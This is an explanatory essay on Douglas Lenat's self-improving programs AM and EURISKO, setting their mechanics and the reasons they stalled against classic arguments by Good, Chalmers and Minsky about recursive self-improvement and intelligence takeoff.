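# Could the Self-Improving AI Programs of the 1980s Have Taken Off?

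## Self-improving programs and the idea of takeoff

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wrote the computer programs AM and EURISKO in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM, his doctoral project at Stanford University, invented mathematical concepts. EURISKO, its successor, worked on a wider range of subjects, from number theory to the design of fleets for a war game, and could also change the rules that guided its own work. Some observers saw this as the beginning of machines far more intelligent than people. They reasoned that a program that improves itself might use each improvement to find the next, with no obvious place to stop. Others argued that such a program could never get beyond the limits of its design. EURISKO did stop improving, but researchers still dispute why, and how confident anyone could have been in advance that it would.

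### From self-improvement to takeoff

A self-improving program changes its own rules, code or representation (the form in which it stores what it works on) and performs better as a result. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes this from self-modification, which need not improve performance. For example, a computer virus may rewrite its own code to escape detection and then do the same job as before. Self-improvement is common and mostly unexciting. His examples include genetic algorithms, which vary a program's settings at random and keep the variants that score best on a fixed test.

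In recursive self-improvement, each gain must also make the program better at finding the next one. A system that acquires more of the same kind of memory will run better, but it won't be better at improving itself. According to Yampolskiy, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory to qualify, and in 2015 he knew of no working software that met this standard.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. A rapid or "hard" takeoff would take days to months.

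A program can improve itself without taking off, as an optimising compiler shows. Compilers translate the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can optimise its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, for a total of about 24%, after which the gains shrink to nothing. This is real self-improvement, and it runs in a loop, but the faster compiler applies much the same optimisations as the old one, and these have already produced most of the gains they can.

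A program that kept getting better at improving itself might still do so only within a narrow field. For example, a program that became more skilled at shortening code would not learn physics by doing so. A program from 1980 would also have had to reach human level before a takeoff, in the sense above, could begin.

### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. He had the idea by 1959, when, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The version everyone quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints his own note on the text, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January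 1963, and he finished a first draft that April. The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

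Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out that condition.

The philosopher David Chalmers explained the step from 3 to 4. If people designed the first such machine, and it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. The argument depends on what Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

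Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, on any chosen scale. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start, and Chalmers suggests roughly 100 times human intelligence as a mark for superintelligence. Now take his example of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never passes about 1.22. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer can learn very little from a first success at self-improvement about which one is under way.

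Besides diminishing returns, the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thinks the argument works if the thesis holds for even one kind of system over a long enough stretch.

Good's steps contain no timetable. The case for a rapid takeoff usually relies on a separate argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If designers double the speed of computers every two years, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Physical limits would end the series at some point. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level to greater-than-human AI and decades more for the step to superintelligence. He granted that years would not be unreasonable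 and that some people would say days.

Good had a very different kind of machine in mind from EURISKO. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he thought it more probable than not that one would exist within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge (1993) helped to keep in circulation with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and no program of the 1980s came close to that. But Chalmers points out that a system far below human level would in principle set off the same process if it could make itself significantly better, and then do so again from its new level. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with that capacity, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it. Whether EURISKO could have taken off therefore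 depends on whether a system less intelligent than humans can keep improving itself in this way.

### Minsky's prediction

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a prediction that fits Lenat's programs better. He published it in "Artificial Intelligence", a September 1966 article in Scientific American, and the magazine reprinted part of it fifty years later (Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*). Yampolskiy also dates Good's paper to 1966, but the volume containing it has a 1965 copyright, so Good published first.

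Minsky wrote that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programmers have devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Such a program, in his view, must understand, at least crudely, how it solves problems and be able to tell when a change has made it better, but it need not outdo people at everything. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet these requirements. The programs of 1966 fell short, he wrote in Scientific American, because they could "only deal with the improvement of programs much simpler than themselves". In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky wrote that it was hard to say how close the threshold was.

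The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold for automata that build other automata. Below a critical size, in the words Yampolskiy quotes, the process is "degenerative", and each automaton builds something simpler than itself. Above that size, the process can become explosive. If so, two programs on either side of the threshold might look much alike but develop very differently.

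EURISKO is an awkward test of Minsky's prediction. Lenat stored the program's control procedure, the loop that chooses what to do next, in a form that the program could edit, which goes at least some way towards meeting Minsky's first condition. *EURISKO*, Lenat's main account of the program, published in 1983, reports that its attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs". Lenat put this down to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. One can fairly answer that EURISKO therefore lacked the genuine capacity Minsky described, so his prediction survives. But by that reasoning no stalled program could ever count against the prediction, because stalling would itself show that the capacity was not genuine.

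### Symbolic AI around 1980

Lenat worked in symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time. A symbolic program stores information as explicit structures, such as lists of words, and changes them by explicit rules, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical connection strengths. In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the symbolic approach, explained that such a program needs a generator that produces candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. In chess the test is easy, since any program can check for checkmate. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so the program must generate possible moves and evaluate them by rough measures.

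The set of all candidates is the search space, and it is usually enormous. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account of Lenat's work, gives the example of Traveller, the war game for which EURISKO designed fleets. Each ship's design involves some fifty factors, and a fleet may have as many as 100 ships. Even if each factor had only two settings, one ship would have 2⁵⁰ possible designs, about a million billion.

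No computer can try every possibility, so a program needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that are often useful but not guaranteed to be right. One of AM's heuristics, in Johnson's paraphrase, was to begin work on any new concept by looking for examples. Another was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Newell and Simon said that, for a system with limited resources, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". If they are right, a program that improves its own heuristics is improving what makes it intelligent, which partly explains why Lenat's project looked so promising.

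Lisp, the programming language that John McCarthy created around 1960, made the project practical. In *LISP*, McCarthy (1980) lists among the language's defining ideas that Lisp programs are themselves Lisp data, which other programs can manipulate. The expression (PLUS X X) adds X to itself, but it is also an ordinary list of three items. A program that replaces the first item with TIMES turns a procedure for doubling into one for squaring, which it can run immediately. He contrasts this with a rival language, POP-2, in which a program could produce another program only as a string of characters. Lisp made it easy for a program to edit a program, but it did not ensure that the edited version would be useful.

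Lenat's other tool was the structured record. EURISKO keeps each concept and each heuristic in a record called a unit, and each unit consists of named fields called slots. The unit for set union, the operation that merges two sets, has an IsA slot that lists the classes it belongs to and a Worth slot that holds 650, on a scale from 0 to 1000 for how valuable EURISKO takes the unit to be. The slots have units of their own. These are some entries from the unit that describes IsA, as Lenat printed it:

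| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| IsA | Slot |
| Inverse | Examples |
| Worth | 600 |
| MyCreator | D. Lenat |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4/4/79, 12:01 |

Because of the Inverse entry, whenever EURISKO records that a thing belongs to a class, it also adds that thing to the class's list of examples. This sort of rule is stored in a slot, so the program can inspect and alter it like any other entry.

### Dates

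- **1976:** Stanford accepts AM as Lenat's doctoral dissertation. By then, Johnson reports, he is already at work on EURISKO.
- **1976 to about 1984:** Lenat develops EURISKO, first at Carnegie Mellon University and from 1978 at Stanford. He publishes his main account of it in 1983.
- **1984:** Lenat joins MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and starts Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that computers can use.
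- **1998 and 2008:** Debates about takeoff bring the question of the programs' meaning back. Most of the discussion takes place outside universities; Chalmers lists Nick Bostrom (1998) and Robin Hanson (2008) among the few academic exceptions.
- **2023:** Lenat dies on 31 August. He had kept his source code private, but later that year word spreads that code for AM and EURISKO has turned up in public archives. In 2024 a programmer shows EURISKO running again.

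### Three questions

People who cite EURISKO in arguments about takeoff tend to mix up what the programs did, why they stopped, and whether anyone had good reason to be sure beforehand that they would stop. Some argue that EURISKO must have been close to something dangerous because it beat human players at a complicated game, but that win does not show what the program would have gone on to do. Others argue that nobody ever needed to worry because EURISKO ran out of ideas, as if people had known in advance that it would.

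The record of what the programs did is imperfect, and most of it comes from Lenat, who influenced the results himself. Johnson writes that Lenat left EURISKO running overnight and in the morning read the results, encouraged the conjectures that looked fruitful and weeded out mistakes. Any claim about what the program achieved therefore has to exclude what he contributed.

Lenat's explanation of why the programs stopped changed over time. He first thought AM had failed because it lacked new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. After several years of work on EURISKO, he put more emphasis on representation. He argued that small edits to Lisp code had happened to produce good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, whereas the same edits to heuristics almost always produced useless rules.

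Whether anyone could have been sure beforehand that the programs would stall depends on what people knew at the time, and Lenat found his explanation only after years of experiment. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that after AM it had seemed "straight-forward" to add the study of heuristics as one more field for the program to explore. It proved much harder. Lenat knew the programs best, and even he expected too much of the method. His mistake supports the sceptics of the day, but it also suggests that nobody yet had a theory for predicting where such a program would stall.

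## How AM invented mathematical concepts and why it ran dry

Lenat gave AM some elementary set theory and a stock of heuristics, but no particular problem to solve, and it defined new concepts until the computer ran out of memory. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes the program as a mass of knowledge that keeps enlarging itself. But while AM could immediately use a new concept to build others, it had difficulty forming useful new heuristics, so it moved into increasingly advanced mathematics with almost the same heuristics it started with.

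### The agenda loop

AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, bags (unordered collections that can contain the same thing more than once), equality, union and composition (doing one operation after another). Each concept had about two dozen slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, Worth and so on, and most of them were empty. The thesis gives the number of heuristics as 250 in its summary and 242 in its appendix, while *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) gives 243.

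All of AM's work consisted of small tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets". The program kept these tasks on a list called the agenda and repeated the following steps:

1. Take the task with the highest priority. Priority depends on the reasons that heuristics have given for doing the task, and often on the Worth of the concept it deals with.
2. Find the relevant heuristics. AM starts at the concept in question and climbs to more and more general ones, collecting heuristics on the way. A rule about operations, for example, also applies to compositions, because every composition is an operation.
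3. Run those heuristics until they finish or the time for the task runs out (about 30 seconds of computing, on average). They can fill slots, define new concepts or propose new tasks.
4. Score any new concept. A composition of two operations, for instance, starts with the average of their Worths, which later findings can raise or lower.
5. Put the new tasks on the agenda, with the reasons for them, and start again.

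*Results* (1976), the thesis chapter on AM's runs, reports several experiments with this loop. When Lenat set every starting Worth to 200, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took roughly three times as long. When he made AM choose at random among the top 20 tasks, it was also about three times slower. When he combined the equal Worths with an agenda that never dropped a task and a random choice among all of them, AM became at least a hundred times slower.

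Lenat concluded from that last experiment that an unlimited number of processors, running every task on the agenda at once, would make big discoveries at an ever faster pace. He expected the speed-up because the agenda would grow exponentially, so the number of processors would have to grow exponentially too. This differs from a takeoff through self-improvement because AM itself would get no better at finding the next good idea.

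### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

The same chapter lists, task by task, what AM did in one better-than-average run. AM spent its first forty tasks on sets, bags and lists, and then tried to find examples of equality.

According to Lenat, AM then looked for examples of equality by picking pairs of sets at random and testing whether they were equal. Hardly any were. This triggered the heuristic for concepts with few examples, which applies when more than 90% of the cases tried fail, and AM added the task of generalising equality to its agenda.

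The Lisp definition of equality compares two lists from the front. They are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. With another heuristic, AM can make a looser concept by deleting one of two such tests joined by "and". Deleting the test on the rest leaves "has the same first element as", which produced nothing useful. Deleting the test on the first elements leaves a program that only checks whether both lists run out at the same point, which gave AM the concept "has the same length as".

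AM then applied CANONIZE, one of the operations Lenat had given it. CANONIZE takes two relations, one looser than the other, and looks for a function *f* that turns the loose one into the strict one. Here it needed an *f* for which

*x* has the same length as *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*y*).

The function AM constructed replaces every element with the symbol T. The lists (A B C) and (D E F) have the same length, so both turn into (T T T). AM then defined the set of everything this function can produce, namely bags containing only T's. Lenat renamed this set "Numbers".

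The program went on to restrict its bag operations to this set, and they turned out to be arithmetic:

| Operation on bags | Example with T's | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T T T T) | Add2 |
| Intersection | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T) | Minimum |
| Deletion of one element | (T T T) gives (T T) | SUB1 |
| Difference | (T T T) without (T T) gives (T) | Subtract |

The claim that AM had discovered numbers depended on Lenat's choice of name, although the calculations did not, since two T's and three T's make five T's whatever the set is called. Kenneth Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, points out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that (T T T) was just one particular object to the program. Lenat was the one who connected it with the class of all collections of three things, by calling it a number. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*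 (1983), Lenat admits that most of the names AM and EURISKO made up were uninspired mergers of old names, and that the programs often prompted a human for better ones.

AM discovered multiplication through substitution. To combine (T T) with (T T T), it replaced each T in the first bag with the whole second bag, then removed the inner brackets, which left six T's. According to Lenat, AM later arrived at the same operation in three other ways, including repeated addition. AM treated such coincidences as a sign of value, so it gave multiplication a high Worth.

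One of AM's heuristics was to study the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it, so 12 gives (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM composed this with a form of union and obtained the divisors of a number. Its programs for both operations were very slow, and the user supplied better ones, as he had for square roots. Yet *Results* also states that AM had no help from the user in its best run, which presumably means no help in choosing what to do.

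The next heuristic is to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result. AM therefore defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor, so it lowered the Worth of both concepts. The numbers with two divisors are the primes. Those with three all turned out to be perfect squares (9, for example, has the divisors 1, 3 and 9), and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the Worth of both sets because of this unexpected link, which gave it a reason to keep working on primes.

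AM restricted the inverse of multiplication to bags of primes and found exactly one such bag for every number it tried, which is the unique factorisation theorem. It then tried the inverse of addition, which produced, in Lenat's words, "hordes of boring conjectures", so AM restricted this to even numbers and bags of primes. Every even number it tried had at least one such bag. The user renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture", after the statement that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

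AM's conjecture may have been weaker than Goldbach's, which is hard because it allows only two primes. AM's inverse of addition, as defined in the list of tasks, returns bags of any size. Under that definition the conjecture is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. But a note on a later task refers to sums of two primes, so perhaps AM looked only at pairs.

AM could not prove anything, and some of its conjectures were false. For example, it conjectured that if a product is a perfect square, the numbers multiplied must be squares too, although 2 × 8 = 16. Still, getting from equality to primes was impressive for a program that started without numbers. But when Lenat removed equality from the starting concepts, AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers. Instead, it explored variations of its data structures and produced many dull results about them.

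### The decline

A typical run lasted about 200 tasks and an hour of computing time. It ended because AM ran out of memory, but *Results* says AM's performance was already getting worse by then, so a bigger machine would probably not have helped.

Johnson reports that AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after its first 200 discoveries. The first figure is only rough. In his thesis Lenat estimated that AM had found 25 winning concepts and 100 acceptable ones, and had wasted effort on 60 losers. The 62.5% probably comes from dividing the 125 good concepts by a total rounded up to 200. Lenat's own total of 185 would give 68%, and in 1982 he wrote that about half of the new concepts were reasonable. Lenat was the main judge in every case. But the fall to under 10% is far larger than these discrepancies, and Lenat had no obvious motive to invent it.

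Some of the late concepts had no examples, such as numbers that are both odd and even. AM also defined prime triples, three consecutive primes with gaps of two, and conjectured that 3, 5, 7 is the only one. This is true because one of any three numbers spaced two apart is divisible by 3, but AM had no way to find that reason. Near the end of the listed run, it was composing compositions with other compositions. Very few of the results were good, and many repeated operations it already had.

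Lenat's first explanation, that AM lacked heuristics for the new fields, fits the case of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. AM had no heuristics for twin primes, primes, divisors, multiplication or addition. It found a few specific rules only after it had worked back through these concepts to set union, and those rules were of little use in number theory.

If this was the whole problem, heuristics about numbers should have fixed it. Lenat added some by hand, and by Johnson's account they raised the hit rate only slightly. He may have added too few, or the wrong ones, but a trial in plane geometry also suggests that missing heuristics were not the whole problem. The thesis says that AM did fairly well there without new heuristics and rediscovered the congruence and similarity of triangles. But in 1982 Lenat wrote that AM had soon begun to thrash in geometry too, and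 that adding geometry heuristics had delayed the collapse without preventing it.

### Short programs and good mathematics

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, offered a different explanation in 1983 and 1984. They looked at what AM was doing when it made a new concept. Each concept's definition was a small Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The definition of SetOfSets, a set whose members are all sets, looked like this:

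```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The program takes an object *s*, checks that it satisfies the definition of a set, and then checks that every member of *s* does too. AM could generalise this by replacing the word Set with List in both places. The new program tests for lists whose members are all lists. AM treated the new program as the definition of a worthwhile concept, which in this case it was. It gave the concept a record of its own and later looked for examples.

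AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and many of these happened to define useful mathematical concepts. Lenat credits this to the people who shaped Lisp, including John McCarthy and the logician Alonzo Church. Lisp can express common mathematical functions in very few words. "Set" and "List" are single words in it, so AM could get from one useful idea to another by changing a word. Lenat wrote that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

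Length matters because the number of possible definitions grows exponentially with it. Suppose a definition has three blanks and a program can fill each with any of 100 concepts, giving a million possibilities. If a few thousand of these are useful, a program with modest guidance will keep finding them. For definitions of about twenty significant words, Lenat put the number of possibilities at 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, and judged the interesting share negligible.

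AM's definitions got longer because it built new concepts out of earlier ones. When it composed two operations, for example, it joined their definitions. Early definitions took a couple of lines, but later ones typically filled half a page. AM still edited them in the same way, but a small change to a long program usually spoils it or makes no interesting difference. On this account, each new layer of concepts made the next layer harder to find, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each advance to make the next one easier.

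Lenat lists four things that could have helped: new editing operations, new heuristics, a new set of slots that would make the definitions short again, and a human expert working alongside the program. He considered the new slots and the human expert the most powerful. In EURISKO he first tried to get new heuristics, by treating heuristics as data that the program could edit.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objected that nobody had tested any of these explanations. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online AI digest, Dietterich (1987) proposed that AM worked because its operations for making concepts very often produce interesting mathematics, regardless of the heuristics or the language. He cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, that applied a set of such operations by brute force. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, square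 roots, exponentiation and logarithms without changing the inside of any definition.

The record of AM's run gives Dietterich a good deal of support. Most of the steps from numbers to Goldbach's conjecture compose, invert or restrict whole operations, which AM could have done in another language. But the first step, from equality to equal length, depended on cutting a test out of a Lisp definition, and without that step AM would have had no numbers to work on. Shen's result is about why AM succeeded and leaves open why it stopped. If useful concepts are common among simple combinations and rare among complicated ones, a brute-force program should run out of them too.

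### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Early explanations relied on Lenat's own description of AM, which Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, two computer scientists in Britain, examined closely in *AM* (1984). They argued that AM performed impressively but that its techniques were obscure, which made it a poor foundation for further research. Lenat's thesis presents a simple loop that runs a few hundred separate rules. Ritchie and Hanna worked through the rules in the appendix and found that many could not run as printed, or did not fit the loop.

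Some of AM's rules apply only "after trying" something else, and the loop as described has no obvious way to check that. Other rules, as printed, lack conditions they would need. Some of the most important passages, on how AM writes new definitions, mention "hacks" without explaining them. A reader might well suspect that Lenat added special code to produce the discoveries he wanted.

Lenat and Brown's article follows the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat conceded many of the details. AM went through the relevant rules twice and kept a record of what it had tried, so a rule could run only after others had failed. He had left some conditions out of the printed rules to avoid repeating the section headings. He had often coded several printed rules as one large piece of Lisp, so in a sense AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He insisted that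 the loop was as he had described it and that the complications were in the rules. He also denied that the "hacks" contained any mathematics, saying they were knowledge about how to write code in his dialect of Lisp.

This reply answers the charge of cheating better than the charge of obscurity. Lenat agreed that the passages on writing code were central to how AM worked, but the thesis explained them least. A reader in 1976 would have credited AM's discoveries to its heuristics about mathematics, as Lenat did.

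### CANONIZE and closure

Haase examined the program more closely and found a fault in one of its most important parts. In his view, a discovery program can keep going only if it can use what it produces as input for the next round, a property he called closure. Without closure, a program can combine only the concepts it started with, and it eventually runs out of combinations worth trying. With 115 concepts, for example, an operation that combines two of them has 115 × 115 = 13,225 possible inputs. If the program can reuse the results as inputs, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

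Many of AM's heuristics satisfied this condition. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM could define their overlap as a new concept, then look for overlaps between that and other concepts. It could also restrict an operation to a smaller set, creating a new operation that it could restrict again.

CANONIZE did not. Mathematically, it should work on any relation that sorts things into classes, as "has the same length as" sorts lists by length. Haase found that AM's version could recognise only a few such relations, which its code identified by reordering a list's elements or by adding, deleting or altering one. The bags of T's it produced had no further structure for it to work on, so it was of no use after its first result, and AM used it only once.

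A version that satisfied closure might have gone on from numbers to new kinds of number. For example, it could have sorted whole numbers by their remainder when divided by 5, or sorted pairs of numbers into fractions, with 1/2 and 2/4 in the same class. Haase gave his own program, Cyrano, a replacement for CANONIZE designed to make such discoveries, but in 1987 he could only predict that it would.

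Haase thought that heuristics of this kind contributed significantly to AM's failure. They explain why it moved up to a new level of mathematics only once, from sets to numbers. They explain less about the falling hit rate, because closure only guarantees that a program has something to work on. AM could use its compositions of compositions as input for more compositions, but nearly all of them were worthless.

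## How EURISKO rewrote its own heuristics

AM's heuristics were blocks of Lisp code that it could run but not inspect or change. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a unit, in the same format as a mathematical concept, so one heuristic could examine another, edit it or use it to make a new one. Lenat needed about six years to get good results from this change, and much of the progress came from improving the format.

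### Heuristics as units

One of EURISKO's heuristics is called Generalize-rare-predicate. A predicate is a test that comes out true or false, and this heuristic recommends looking for looser versions of any predicate that is rarely true. It is the rule that took AM from equality to "has the same length as". These are some of its slots, in simplified wording, from the unit that Lenat printed in *The Nature of Heuristics*:

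| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| If-truly-relevant | Predicate P is true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If-resources-available | At least 10 seconds of computing and 300 cells of memory |
| Then-add-task-to-agenda | Fill in the Generalizations slot of P |
| Then-modify-slots | Lower P's Worth by 10% and raise that of its generalisations by 20% |
| Good-examples | From set equality to same length |
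| Bad-examples | From set equality to same first element |
| Worth | 600 |

To run a heuristic, EURISKO joins the entries in the heuristic's If and Then slots into one Lisp expression and compiles it. It keeps the compiled code and updates it when one of the slots changes, so editing a slot changes what the heuristic does.

Other heuristics can take this unit as input. One of them lowers the Worth of anything whose many results have been worthless. It works equally well on set operations and on other heuristics, since both have a Worth slot and a record of results. Lenat therefore saw no need for metarules, a separate class of rules for handling rules. But EURISKO later defined such a class, mainly for aesthetic reasons, and kept it because rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat explains that testing one new rule can mean making and testing a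 dozen new concepts.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describes a rule that looks for two slots of a unit that can hold the same kind of thing, then writes a heuristic for studying cases in which they hold the same value. From the unit for functions, it produced a heuristic for giving a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It also produced one for finding inputs that a function returns unchanged. AM already had the heuristic about repeated inputs, so that result is better evidence that EURISKO could find good rules than that it could find new ones.

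In another of Lenat's examples, a heuristic revised itself. It was slow and tended to set off a lot of further work. When it ran on its own unit, it produced a copy with one extra condition, that plenty of computing time must be available. The copy proved more useful, the original's Worth fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original. This self-improvement was real but modest. The copy was better at choosing when to run, but it looked for the same things as the original.

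### Three nested loops

EURISKO kept AM's agenda but put it inside a larger loop. The program works at three levels, and at each level it selects something, works on it, and carries out a post-mortem:

1. **Topic:** EURISKO selects a broad field, such as number theory or games, and works on it for minutes or, rarely, days. Each topic has its own agenda.
2. **Task:** It takes the best task from that agenda, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and works on it until the time runs out or the relevant rules have nothing more to do.
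3. **Rule:** It picks a heuristic that might help with the task, tests its conditions and, if they hold, carries out its actions.

The topics were new, and EURISKO started with eight of them. Lenat thought that research in any field slows down between bursts of discovery, so a program that changed the subject at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries. EURISKO sent each new task to the topics it fell under, so a task about palindromes went to both number theory and aesthetics.

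At the task level, EURISKO also chose a rule interpreter, the procedure that set the order for checking conditions and carrying out actions. If time was short, for instance, it checked early whether each rule had enough time to run. Occasionally it built a new interpreter for the task.

In the post-mortem of a rule, EURISKO records only the time and memory the rule used and the units it created. After a task, EURISKO also considers what went wrong. It usually puts a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time. Heuristics that judge other heuristics depend on these records of how often a rule has run and with what results.

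### Long blocks of code

When Lenat first let the heuristics work on each other, in 1976, "the results were terrible". Each heuristic had a unit, but only two of the unit's slots, IF and THEN, determined what the heuristic did. Each of these slots held a large block of Lisp, often more than a page long. EURISKO changed the blocks with the same sort of operators that AM had used on mathematical definitions, such as swapping one function for another or deleting a condition. AM's operators had stopped working well once its definitions reached half a page, and the heuristics were longer than that from the start.

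Lenat solved this by breaking up the blocks of code. Many heuristics, for example, ended by printing a message. Lenat and his colleagues created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing instructions there and left out the details those instructions shared. They did the same for other kinds of test and action until no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operators began to produce a high percentage of good rules.

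The program can also use a slot's name to identify what its contents are for. An entry in ThenDefineNewConcepts creates new units, usually by copying an existing one with some changes, and should take about 10 seconds per unit. If an operator replaces this entry with another of the same kind, the result has a reasonable chance of making sense. An operator that changes one word in a 60-line block has no such information to guide the change.

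With the right slots, EURISKO could express a whole heuristic as a single word. The slot DefinedUsing lists what EURISKO used to define a concept, and GoodConjecUnits lists the concepts that have interesting links with it. For primes, both slots contain "divisors of". EURISKO found the same overlap in several other concepts and added the word GoodConjecUnits to the unit that describes DefinedUsing. From then on, whenever it defined one concept using another, it looked for interesting conjectures about the two.

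Such shortcuts depend on suitable slots, and each new subject needs its own. When EURISKO worked on microchip design, the Parts slot of some devices filled with hundreds of entries. A heuristic for overfull slots then led EURISKO to replace Parts with narrower slots, such as Gates and DopedRegions. Lenat reports that EURISKO defined, on average, one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The proportion was higher in mathematics, where about 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot.

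In principle, this solved the problem that had stopped AM. A program that keeps improving its vocabulary can keep its definitions short, so its later discoveries need not be harder to make than its earlier ones. But people did much of this work for EURISKO. Lenat and his colleagues had spent years learning which slots were useful, and the program mostly extended their system by splitting or combining existing slots. Lenat wrote that an open-ended search for new representations might be possible someday, but that nobody yet had enough experience to write the rules for it.

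### Learning from a bad edit

Lenat's example of how EURISKO learned from its mistakes concerns a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and under another heuristic anything with such a record is worth generalising, so EURISKO added that task to its agenda. It later carried out the task by replacing the AND that joined the conditions in H12's If-Potentially-Relevant slot with OR. This is a logically correct generalisation, because "A or B" is true whenever "A and B" is true, and in other cases too.

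But it was no use. If-Potentially-Relevant is only a quick first check, and a rule that passes it still has to pass a stricter one, If-Truly-Relevant. The new version, H12′, passed the first check much more often but the second no more often than before, and it didn't save any noticeable time either. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
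- Never generalise the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot (the word, such as AND or OR, that joins its conditions).

A single failure was not enough to tell which of these rules was right, and most of them were probably too broad. EURISKO therefore gave each rule only some chance of taking effect and kept detailed records of their performance. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

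A year earlier, Lenat had told a similar story about a heuristic called H13. In that version, EURISKO replaced AND with a function that ignored the second condition, and the altered rule flooded the program with worthless tasks until another heuristic detected the problem. EURISKO again learned to leave AND alone. Lenat adds that it made the rule for this from existing templates, so it did not have to work out what form a lesson should take. The two stories may describe the same incident or separate ones.

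H13 also provides the best measurement of how useful such lessons were. Under this rule, EURISKO should try making more specialised versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so EURISKO applied the rule to H13 and produced 298 new heuristics, nearly all of them worthless. Some differed from H13 only in their English description, which has no effect on what a rule does.

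Lenat then started EURISKO again from the beginning, but kept the four new heuristics to which it had given the highest Worth. One said to specialise only slots that determine what a rule does, and another was the rule about AND. These are the results when H13 applied to itself in each run:

| New heuristics | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
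| Different only in appearance | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower, with the same effect when they applied | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The second run needed 75 tasks instead of 500, and 9 minutes of computing instead of 34. The hit rate for H13's offspring rose from 0.7% to 5%. EURISKO had become better at finding heuristics, in that it wasted much less effort, and it had done so by using heuristics it had made itself. This is the closest EURISKO came to recursive self-improvement in Lenat's published results.

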